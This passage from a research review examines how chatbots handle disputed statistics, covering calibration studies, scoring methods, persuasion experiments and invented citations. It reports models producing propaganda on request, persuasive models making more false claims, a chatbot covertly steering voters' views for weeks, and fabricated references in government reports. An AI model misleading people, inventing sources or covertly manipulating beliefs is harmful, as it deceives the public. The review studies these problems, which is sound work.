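The strongest contrary evidence comes from research on Russian propaganda. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that 33% of chatbot answers repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence language models. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had included in its count some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

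In a study published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a false claim.

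Nearly all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to questions about narrow claims that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause was a "data void", a subject on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than successful manipulation of the models. They would expect Pravda links in answers to more general questions too if the propaganda had broadly influenced the chatbots. They acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps deliberately, but found no sign that this one had.

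The 5% figure is encouraging but less precise than it would be with 416 independent answers, because the chatbots were asked only 13 different questions and three of the four gave almost the same answers each time. If one of those three accepted a single false claim in all eight attempts, the figure would rise by almost two percentage points.

There are also reasons to expect a higher rate for weakly sourced social statistics. Journalists look for Kremlin disinformation and publish corrections, while few people have a reason to correct a charity's poverty figure. The Pravda sites are also known for unreliable content, whereas the 70% figure appears in a UN report and on the websites of respected organisations. Learning to discount notorious websites would not by itself lead a chatbot to discount those sources.

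Some of these statistics fit the idea of a data void well. A search for the share of the world's land that women own returns plenty of pages but no reliable global figure. Better search software would not help, because nobody has carried out the necessary survey. For the 70% poverty figure, by contrast, the World Bank's household data and Marcoux's calculation are available, so a chatbot that repeats the figure after a search has either missed the better evidence or given it too little weight.

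## How well do models express doubt about disputed numbers?

A chatbot that finds conflicting figures can still give a useful answer if it shows how uncertain they are. For example, it can say that a number has an 80% chance of being between 20 and 30. If the chatbot is well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges it gives with that confidence will contain the right answer.

### How to score a range

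Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the correct answer. A model asked for 80% ranges can easily achieve exactly 80% coverage without providing any useful information. It could answer "zero to a trillion" to eight questions out of ten and give obviously wrong ranges for the other two.

The interval score, which Robert Winkler published in 1972, also penalises width. Lower scores are better:

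score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance between the range and the answer

The distance is zero if the range contains the answer. α is the intended chance of a miss, which is 0.2 for an 80% range, so every unit of distance adds 10 points. If the answer is 34, the range 20 to 30 has a width of 10 and misses by 4, so it scores 10 + 40 = 50. The range 10 to 40 contains the answer and scores 30. If the answer had been 25, the narrower range would have had the better score, 10 against 30.

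A model gets its best average score by reporting its real uncertainty. Raising the top of an 80% range by one unit always loses 1 point, but prevents a 10-point loss if the answer is higher still. This improves the expected score only while the chance of a higher answer is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side, and a wider range makes the expected score worse.

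### Are models' ranges wide enough?

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used this score in FermiEval, a test made from 1,000 Science Olympiad estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), so a model only has to get the rough size right. The researchers kept 500 questions for testing. Their main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper calls Grok 3 mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another.

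The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for more confidence hardly changed the coverage, as these results for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Coverage requested | Ranges the model wrote | Ranges built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer instead of using the ranges it wrote. The better coverage suggests that these probabilities contained more information about the model's uncertainty than its written ranges did. But at the 90% level, the ranges built from probabilities had a worse interval score than the written ones, despite their better coverage.

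Epstein and colleagues also tried a correction called conformal prediction. They measured how far the right answers fell outside each model's ranges on practice questions, then widened all its ranges on new questions by the amount needed to reach the target coverage. This brought coverage close to the target for all three models. The average interval score improved by 25% for 90% ranges and by 59% for 99% ranges (the paper's abstract gives 54%).

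The correction would be hard to use on disputed social statistics, because it needs similar questions with known answers. It can also make a range too wide to be useful. For example, widening "1% to 2% of women" by a factor of ten at each end would give "0.1% to 20%".

More recent models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about numbers that were not yet known, such as the size of a shortage in the silver market. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true number most often, at 79%, followed by Grok 4 at 76%, GPT-5.4 at 75% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 74%. DeepSeek v3.2 managed 62%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than older ones from the same company.

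Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000, as many national totals of victims are. Few people who ask a chatbot about crime will think to request a 90% range, and coverage also fell when the researchers did not specify a confidence level, from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6.

About a tenth of the questions were about crime and law, but they asked about future events, so the news would eventually settle them. Disputed figures about the past, such as how many Americans used a gun in self-defence in 1993, can't be settled by waiting.

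### What is a model's estimate worth?

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and set its centre and spread, rather than give only a range. The test covers 178 real statistics on Americans' health, pay in job adverts and company funding. Many describe unusual groups, such as adults over 40 who have diabetes and high cholesterol and take medication for depression. A program picked the combinations of characteristics at random, so the answers are unlikely to appear in training text.

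The researchers compared each model's estimate with one from a tiny random sample, such as the average weight of five people picked at random from a group. The models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 235B) were mostly no more accurate than such samples. The next table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the sample's.

| | Against a sample of 5 | Against a sample of 30 |
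|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% |
| Pay | 37% | 9% |

The models' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on health statistics, but not reliably on pay or funding. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made no important difference. Even so, in all three fields, adding o4-mini's estimate to a sample of five gave a better result than the sample alone about 70% of the time.

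An estimate "worth five samples" is much less informative about a rare experience than about an average weight. If 1% of women have experienced something in the past year, a random sample of five women will include none of them 95% of the time. A model could easily give a better estimate than that sample and still be far from the true prevalence. Renda and colleagues also calculated each answer from a single dataset with a fixed definition, so none of their statistics was contested.

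### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Most people would rather ask a chatbot how sure it is than ask for a probability distribution. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by asking how sure they were. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

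The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. One set of questions gave a person's sex and minimum age, then asked the model to guess the age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was close. The true chance came from official life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was under 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

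The reasoning models did much better on this task. Their average confidence was 53.5%, almost the same as their average chance of being right, 54.2%. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a 52.8% chance of being right. This is encouraging, though the questions made it unusually obvious that they were hard, and the life tables may have been in the training data.

Later models also tend to report higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet. These percentages are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight.

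The confidence figure also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they reworded the request but kept the answer the same, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold. Repeating the question was also a poor way to catch errors, since four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight came back in all three repeat attempts.

Models' confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models possible answers to exam questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. When they gave their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 percentage points and ranged from under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. When they chose a phrase on a scale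 from "very low" to "very high", it averaged 27 points.

The researchers had written these "own" answers into the conversation, including the wrong options, so the models were not always judging answers they would have chosen. Even so, the result suggests that people who want a second opinion on a chatbot's statistic could benefit from pasting it into a new conversation as their own text. In the experiment, this kind of change reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

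### How much do people rely on confident answers?

Overconfidence does more harm if people act on it. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

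On average, people relied on about 65% of replies that expressed strong certainty. In a separate test on exam questions in five languages, about 15% of the answers GPT-4o gave with strong certainty were wrong. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that someone would accept a confident mistake. In English, people relied on 66% of replies that expressed strong certainty, and 11% of GPT-4o's were wrong, so the estimated risk was about 7.5%. For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated risk was 25%.

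These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions and all three models in the study date from 2024. People might also be more suspicious of a political statistic than of an answer about the capital of Kiribati. But according to the study, people tend to rely even more on plain statements than on ones that express certainty. People could therefore believe a chatbot that says "About 70% of the world's poor are women" even if it doesn't claim to be certain.

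People relied less on hedged replies, but how much less depended on the language. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Counting only phrases like "I think" would not have revealed this difference in reliance.

A numerical range is less open to interpretation, and according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), most research suggests that giving one around an estimate does not undermine trust. That discussion is about public statistics, so the finding may not hold for chatbots.

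### When there is no single right answer

All the tests of accuracy described so far need an answer key, and mistakes in the key can make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic marking had wrongly rejected four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's. Marking against a key that contained the 70% poverty figure would also wrongly reject a model's confident answer of "about half".

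Researchers also tend to exclude disputed questions and uncertain answers. Meyer and colleagues dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer was disputed. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because they had no agreed way to score them. Both decisions were reasonable in a test of settled facts, but these are the cases that a test of contested statistics would most need to include.

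No published study appears to have tested whether models express the right amount of doubt about contested social statistics. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) reports the "calibration" of seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, but it uses the word to mean how closely their safety ratings of Chicago neighbourhoods follow violent-crime rates. A model could rank every neighbourhood correctly and still state a national crime figure with far too much confidence.

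Nobody has measured whether chatbots hedge too much or are overconfident about disputed social statistics, and results on trivia and estimation can't settle the question. Developers may have trained chatbots to be more careful about rape or guns than about trivia, which could make them hedge too much. But chatbots might also be more overconfident on these subjects, because campaigners state their preferred figures so firmly.

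### Doubt about the number and doubt about the question

Two kinds of doubt can produce the same vague answer. The CDC's lifetime figure for American women, for example, is 16%, 21% or 45%, depending on which acts it counts. Even if a model has learned all three figures perfectly, its answer may be vague because the user hasn't specified which one they want. The survey's low response rate might be a separate reason to doubt each figure.

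Manski (2014), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, similarly distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Some uncertainty disappears as agencies revise their early estimates, and some remains because people did not answer a survey. He calls the third kind "conceptual" and writes in his VoxEU column that it "concerns the interpretation of statistics rather than their magnitudes".

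Combining these doubts in one range would be misleading. "Between 16% and 45% of American women have been raped" sounds like an imprecise measurement, but most of the width comes from counting different things. A better answer would give the figure for each definition or ask which one the user means. For example, when Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montréal's population in 2027, it gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million for the metropolitan area and offered a separate estimate if the user meant the city itself.

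Software that measures a model's uncertainty often mixes up the two kinds of doubt as well. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times and check how much the answers vary. Suppose a model answers a question about rape with 16% half the time and 21% the other half. The software would report high uncertainty, even if the model had only switched between two correct definitions.

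*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six measures of uncertainty on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen2.5 7B. High uncertainty predicted wrong answers well when a question had one answer, but poorly when it had several. For example, the question "What is the most common rock in the Earth's crust?" has more than one answer because granite is the most common on the continents, but a different type dominates under the oceans. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that measures based on repeated answers are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question is unambiguous.

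Telling the software which questions were ambiguous improved its predictions. One set of questions came from fact-checking sources. It included questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. These are the closest any of the tests comes to a disputed statistic, but they had yes-or-no answers, and the test portion had only 100 questions.

### Three ways to score a contested statistic

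Researchers could score models' answers against one official figure, against a set of defensible estimates, or on whether they explain where the numbers come from. Defensive gun use in the United States shows the problems with each approach. The estimates described earlier include about 65,000 uses a year from the crime survey, roughly 700,000 from a newer survey, and 2.5 million.

Suppose three chatbots each give an 80% range. Because the estimates differ so much, the table gives width and distance in powers of ten. The range from 10,000 to 10 million, for example, has a width of 3. Lower scores are better.

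| Chatbot's range | Score against 65,000 alone | Average score against all three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 80,000 | 0.20 | 8.33 |
| 60,000 to 2.5 million | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 to 10 million | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If answers are scored against one official figure, the narrow range scores much better, even though it leaves out the whole dispute. A developer could get an excellent score by training the model to repeat the government's number. Choosing one figure as the answer key also favors one side of the debate, since gun-control groups prefer the low figure and gun-rights groups the high one. This method works best for quantities with a reliable official count, which contested quantities rarely have.

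When answers are scored against each of the three estimates and the scores are averaged, the range from 60,000 to 2.5 million scores best, and the penalty for width prevents a model from doing well by giving an enormous range. But averaging treats the three estimates as equally likely to be right, which no evidence supports. Someone also has to decide which studies to include, and a campaign could change the set of estimates by publishing another survey. If the test accepted a single number instead of a range, a chatbot could pass by answering "1.5 million", although none of the three sources gives that figure.

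Researchers might try to avoid choosing the weights themselves by taking them from text. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes MAQA*, a set of ambiguous questions that weights each valid answer by how often it appears alongside the subject in large collections of text. This is a reasonable way to find out what people usually mean by a question, but for a disputed statistic it would give the most weight to the number that campaigners had repeated most often, and models would score better for favoring that number.

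**By what the answer explains.** Markers could check whether an answer names the definition, source, year and range. This comes closest to the expert answers suggested earlier, but a checklist is easy to satisfy with nonsense. Consider this invented reply:

> According to the Justice Department's 2021 crime survey, which counts every use of a gun in self-defence, Americans use guns defensively between 60,000 and 2.5 million times a year.

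The reply contains all four items and would get full marks, but it makes two errors. The survey does not count every use, and its estimate is only the low end of the range. The reply also wrongly attributes the high estimate to the government. Markers would therefore need to check each item against its source and check whether the reply explains why the estimates differ.

A chatbot could also learn to add "estimates vary widely" to everything. As in the test of weak figures proposed earlier, researchers can detect this by including settled figures, such as the number of people killed with guns, which death certificates record fairly reliably. They can then calculate:

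doubt score = share of contested figures with a warning − share of settled figures with a warning

A chatbot that warned about every figure would score 0 (100% of contested figures minus 100% of settled ones), the same as one that never warned. One that warned about 16 of 20 contested figures and 3 of 20 settled ones would score 65 percentage points (80% − 15%). The score measures only whether warnings appear on the right figures, so markers would still need to read the wording of each warning.

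The explanation method is the hardest of the three to game when graders check the sources and include settled figures. It is also the slowest and depends on people agreeing which figures are contested. A group that regards 2.5 million defensive gun uses as established would mark a warning about that figure as needless hedging.

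## What happens when models write for a side in a policy debate?

A legislator's aide preparing for a debate on a gun control bill is more likely to ask a chatbot for a two-minute speech against it than to ask how often Americans use guns in self-defence. The chatbot then chooses the figures. Tests that ask a model direct questions miss this use, even though one speech can reach far more people than one answer.

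### How much does the type of request matter?

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested how models describe 500 events that governments or political movements have misrepresented, such as the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals. They asked the models to write about each event in 11 forms, including a fact-check, a textbook chapter, a policy brief, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models then judged whether each response matched the accepted account.

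When the requests were neutral, the models did best on fact-checks, textbook chapters and structured records. They did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches. Other requests pushed for the false version, for example by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". The table shows how often the responses failed to match the accepted account across all 11 forms.

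| | Neutral requests | Requests for the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The models presented the false version as the truth in only 0.8% to 4.2% of their failures on neutral requests, depending on the model. Far more often, they softened or left out the worst facts, or treated both versions as equally valid.

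The design of the test partly explains the result for debate arguments. Models had to write one paragraph supporting a disputed claim and one opposing it, so following the instructions meant arguing for the false version. The judges accepted this only if the response as a whole favoured the true account. Similarly, it is no surprise that requests for propaganda usually produced propaganda. But people who read the resulting posts will not see the requests.

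The exact percentages are uncertain. One judge rated 8% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers to neutral requests as non-factual, and another rated 28% as non-factual. No historians took part, and all five models were small or medium-sized.

### Asking for support or for a challenge

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, kept the question the same and changed only the instruction. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified or that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. The researchers told the model to focus either on evidence supporting the belief or on evidence challenging it, and to answer yes or no.

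A model that ignored the instruction would still give the answer the instruction called for half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that answer 59% of the time, Apertus 70B 68%, Llama 3.3 70B 73%, Qwen 2.5 72B 75%, GPT-5 Nano 81% and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. A model would score 75% if it changed its answer to suit the instruction in half of the cases and ignored the instruction in the rest.

Stating a belief without asking for support had little effect, with scores between 47% and 57%. This suggests that asking for a one-sided case matters more than revealing which side the user is on. The result is more reassuring than Koopman and Zuccon's finding that models accepted more myths when users said "I truly believe".

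The instruction changed answers even on settled facts, including the question about triangles. Some models justified the change by mentioning curved surfaces, where a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees, so not every changed answer was a mistake. Asking for counterarguments and then demanding a yes or no is also odd. None of the ten topics was a statistic, so the study doesn't show how often a model would change a number to suit its instructions.

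### Why speeches lose their qualifications

A speech has little room to explain why a figure is uncertain. The careful answer on defensive gun use suggested earlier is more than 70 words long, about half of a one-minute speech. A person or model that needs three such figures will probably keep the numbers and cut the explanations.

Pretraining probably pushes a model in the same direction, because speeches and campaign appeals usually state figures without caveats. Asking for one side also affects which estimate the model picks. It might use 2.5 million defensive gun uses in a speech against gun control and 60,000 in a speech for it, but give both figures to someone who asked neutrally. Nobody has tested this on a set of disputed statistics. It does fit the bushfire experiment, in which models often repeated the false arson story in public briefings.

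Speechwriters don't have to be neutral, and it is normal for them to choose the estimate that helps their side, but they mislead people if they leave out what it measures. A speechwriter arguing for gun rights can make the case and say where the number comes from in one short sentence: "Surveys that ask Americans directly suggest more than two million defensive uses a year."

### Do persuasive answers contain more false claims?

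*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model, and rated their agreement again. The 19 models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 beta and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. Most participants talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, while a control group did not.

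Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

They then used GPT-4o to find 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations, and a version of it with web search to check them. The search version rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For GPT-4.5, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% to 62%.

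The same instruction raised the number of claims GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Ten claims at 78% accuracy would include about two inaccurate ones, while 25 claims at 62% would include nine or ten. The listener would also hear about twice as many accurate claims, which helps explain why such conversations feel informative.

The false claims were probably a by-product, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

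This kind of fact-checking would miss many weakly sourced figures. For example, a checker that searches the web could easily approve the 70% poverty figure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used the same procedure, acknowledges that results may depend on what was online at the time.

The link between facts and persuasion also has limits. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI on debates over the minimum wage and university fees for undocumented students, and found that the effect of asking for facts varied. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that providing information changed attitudes, but found no evidence that it led people to sign petitions or donate money. The advantage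 of making many claims also extends to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims predicted which human persuaders did best.

### Can a model make people's beliefs more accurate?

A persuasive model can also correct mistakes. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election, in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. Participants rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, then saw three other responses and could change their rating.

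In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, one of the three came from a bot based on GPT-4o mini, which used news articles and adapted its argument to the reader. Ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and 0.10 points without it. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two groups.) People in the group with the bot also chose to follow other participants whose beliefs were more accurate.

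The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, an advantage ordinary chatbots lack. The experiment therefore shows that accurate information from a bot can spread through a small network, but not that a model can work out which information is accurate. It also doesn't show that adapting the argument helped, because no group saw a bot that gave everyone the same message.

A model arguing for a false claim may be as persuasive as one arguing against it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by about as much, on average, as it lowered belief when told to debunk them. A later correction could undo the effect, but someone who hears a false figure in a speech may never see one.

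### When the evidence does not exist

Models can also invent sources. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the government's system for enforcing the obligations of people on benefits. According to Newsday (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media. In a query released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, one journalist asked about a supposed book on welfare law, cited with a publisher, a year and page numbers.

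Deloitte corrected the references and agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars. It disclosed in the revised report that it had used GPT-4o, as BusinessNow.mt reported. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

A similar problem emerged in Canada that November. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador on the shortage of nurses and doctors, which attributed several fake studies to real researchers. A local news site found the fake studies, and Deloitte promised corrections but stood by its findings.

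A US federal judge found that the health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on references that did not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The invented references appeared where the law required evidence. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI-generated text or references in official and semi-official documents, including one from South Africa. These cases were found because somebody checked, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

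Inventing a reference is different from repeating a weak figure. Anyone who searches for an invented paper should find that it doesn't exist, whereas the UN report that gives the 70% poverty figure is real. An invented reference is a form of laundering, but the claim it supports may still be true. Deleting only the reference would leave an unsourced claim in an official document, which other people could then cite.

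### Do invented references find their way back?

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for non-existent references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites and a library of published biomedical research. They extracted 111 million references and searched academic databases for the titles. Those databases lack some real works, so an unmatched title was not necessarily invented. The researchers therefore measured how much the share of unmatched titles had risen since language models came into wide use.

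If 1.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.9% had none in 2025, the method would count the extra 0.4% as invented. By August 2025, the actual increase was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections. The increase was largest, at 1.9%, in SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities and is the collection closest to policy debates.

These rates implied about 12,700 invented references in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues assumed the trends continued until December and reached a total of 146,932 for the year. That total is therefore a projection from a statistical excess, not a count of references shown to be fake. The rise could partly reflect databases being slow to add new work, but it was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI use, which supports the researchers' explanation.

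When the researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the suspect references were still there. This may overstate the failure of peer review, since some of them may be real but obscure works that reviewers had no reason to remove.

Some invented works now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A researcher who finds such an entry while checking a reference may wrongly conclude that the work exists. The opioid letter is real, but its misprinted title spread between reference lists in much the same way.

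Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn these references from scientific papers, but they did not test whether any model had. There is some direct evidence that chatbots use AI-written sources. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. A small set of chosen questions cannot show how often this happens. A Grokipedia article may be accurate, but a reader could mistake it for an independent source when another model wrote it.

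### Has anyone shown amplification?

None of these studies shows that models have amplified a weakly sourced figure. Hackenburg and colleagues compared having a persuasive conversation with not having one, rather than with doing a web search. Zhao and colleagues estimated what would have happened without language models, but they counted references, not the people who read or believed them.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). On a seven-point scale, chatbot users' agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 and their agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search engine users, the rise was 0.08 and the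 fall was 0.10.

The researchers concluded that the two methods worked equally well, but their result is less certain. They had decided to treat differences of up to 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, but the range of plausible values ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so the true difference could exceed their threshold. For comparison, the effect of researching a topic at all was 0.26. The study is still good evidence against a large harmful effect on ordinary political facts, though it did not focus on weakly sourced figures.

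Amplification also depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. In the UK study's separate survey, up to 13% of eligible voters had used one to research politics before the 2024 election. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot running DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The chatbot secretly argued against some voters' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

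After eight weeks, chatbots that secretly tried to change people's attitudes to a basic income had shifted them by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten of these people never saw their chatbot mention a basic income, but even those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Velez and colleagues reasonably conclude that experiments in which everyone has a political conversation exaggerate the effect of chatbots in everyday life.

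This finding is less reassuring about speeches. Few people may ask a chatbot for a political speech, but each of them can pass a figure on to a large audience. The extra audience for a weak figure would be:

extra audience = number of writers × (share using the figure with a chatbot − share using it without one) × average audience

Suppose 1,000 people each write a speech for an audience of 200. If 20% of them state the weak figure as fact when they use a search engine and 30% do so when they use a chatbot, 20,000 more people hear it with the chatbot. If the chatbot share is only 15%, 10,000 fewer people hear it.

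Researchers could measure those shares by randomly assigning people to write a speech with either a chatbot or a search engine, on topics where a weakly sourced figure is circulating. They would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 20% and 30%. The topics should suit both political sides, and the writers should choose their own prompts, because the type of request affects the answer.

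The experiment would also need to measure what audiences believe. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a chatbot reveals the effect of that assignment, but not of any particular thing the chatbot wrote, because different people have different conversations. Researchers could instead randomly assign readers to see the finished speeches with or without the weak figure. If the figure changed readers' beliefs and appeared more often in speeches written with a chatbot, that would be evidence of amplification.

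## What would make models handle these figures better?

Connecting a chatbot to a database of official statistics should correct an invented growth rate, and statistical agencies and Google have mostly worked on this kind of error. A chatbot that accurately repeats the 70% poverty figure needs a different remedy, because the figure itself is weakly sourced. Instructions to check statistics and training against repetition, both described earlier, are meant to make chatbots more cautious about such figures, but have had mixed results.

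### Fetching figures instead of generating them

The IMF responded to ChatGPT's poor results on growth rates with a tool called StatGPT. According to Tebrake and colleagues, the language model only turns the user's question into a query (a precise request that a database can process), and an official agency's database supplies all the figures.

The *GTDC Portal User Guide*, Global Trusted Data Commons' manual for a website that runs StatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for the US unemployment rate over the last five years. The model has to choose a dataset, here the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, and express the request as filters for country, indicator and period. Software then runs the query, and the database returns the published values. The website displays them as a table or chart, with a link to the source and a record of the processing steps.

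Users can open the filters and change them. In the manual's example, the dates run from January 2020 to December 2025, which is six years, not five. A user can spot and correct that kind of mistake, but a made-up unemployment rate looks just like a real one.

The IMF says that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figures "every time", but if the model chooses the wrong dataset, those figures will measure something the user didn't ask about. In an example from the manual, a user asks for Japan's government debt in 2023, and StatGPT offers two datasets. One gives the debt as a percentage of GDP, and StatGPT recommends it for a general overview. The other actually records what Japan has invested in other governments' debt, so a user who picked it would get an official figure that doesn't measure what the Japanese government owes.

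Google has tested how often such mistakes happen, though with models from 2024. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, connected language models to Data Commons, Google's free collection of public statistics from sources such as the UN and national census bureaus. In their first method, a model wrote its own number and, next to it, a plain-English question for the database, such as how many car thefts there were in Palo Alto. Other software converted the question into a query, and the user saw both numbers. These are the results:

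| | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Number from Data Commons was correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
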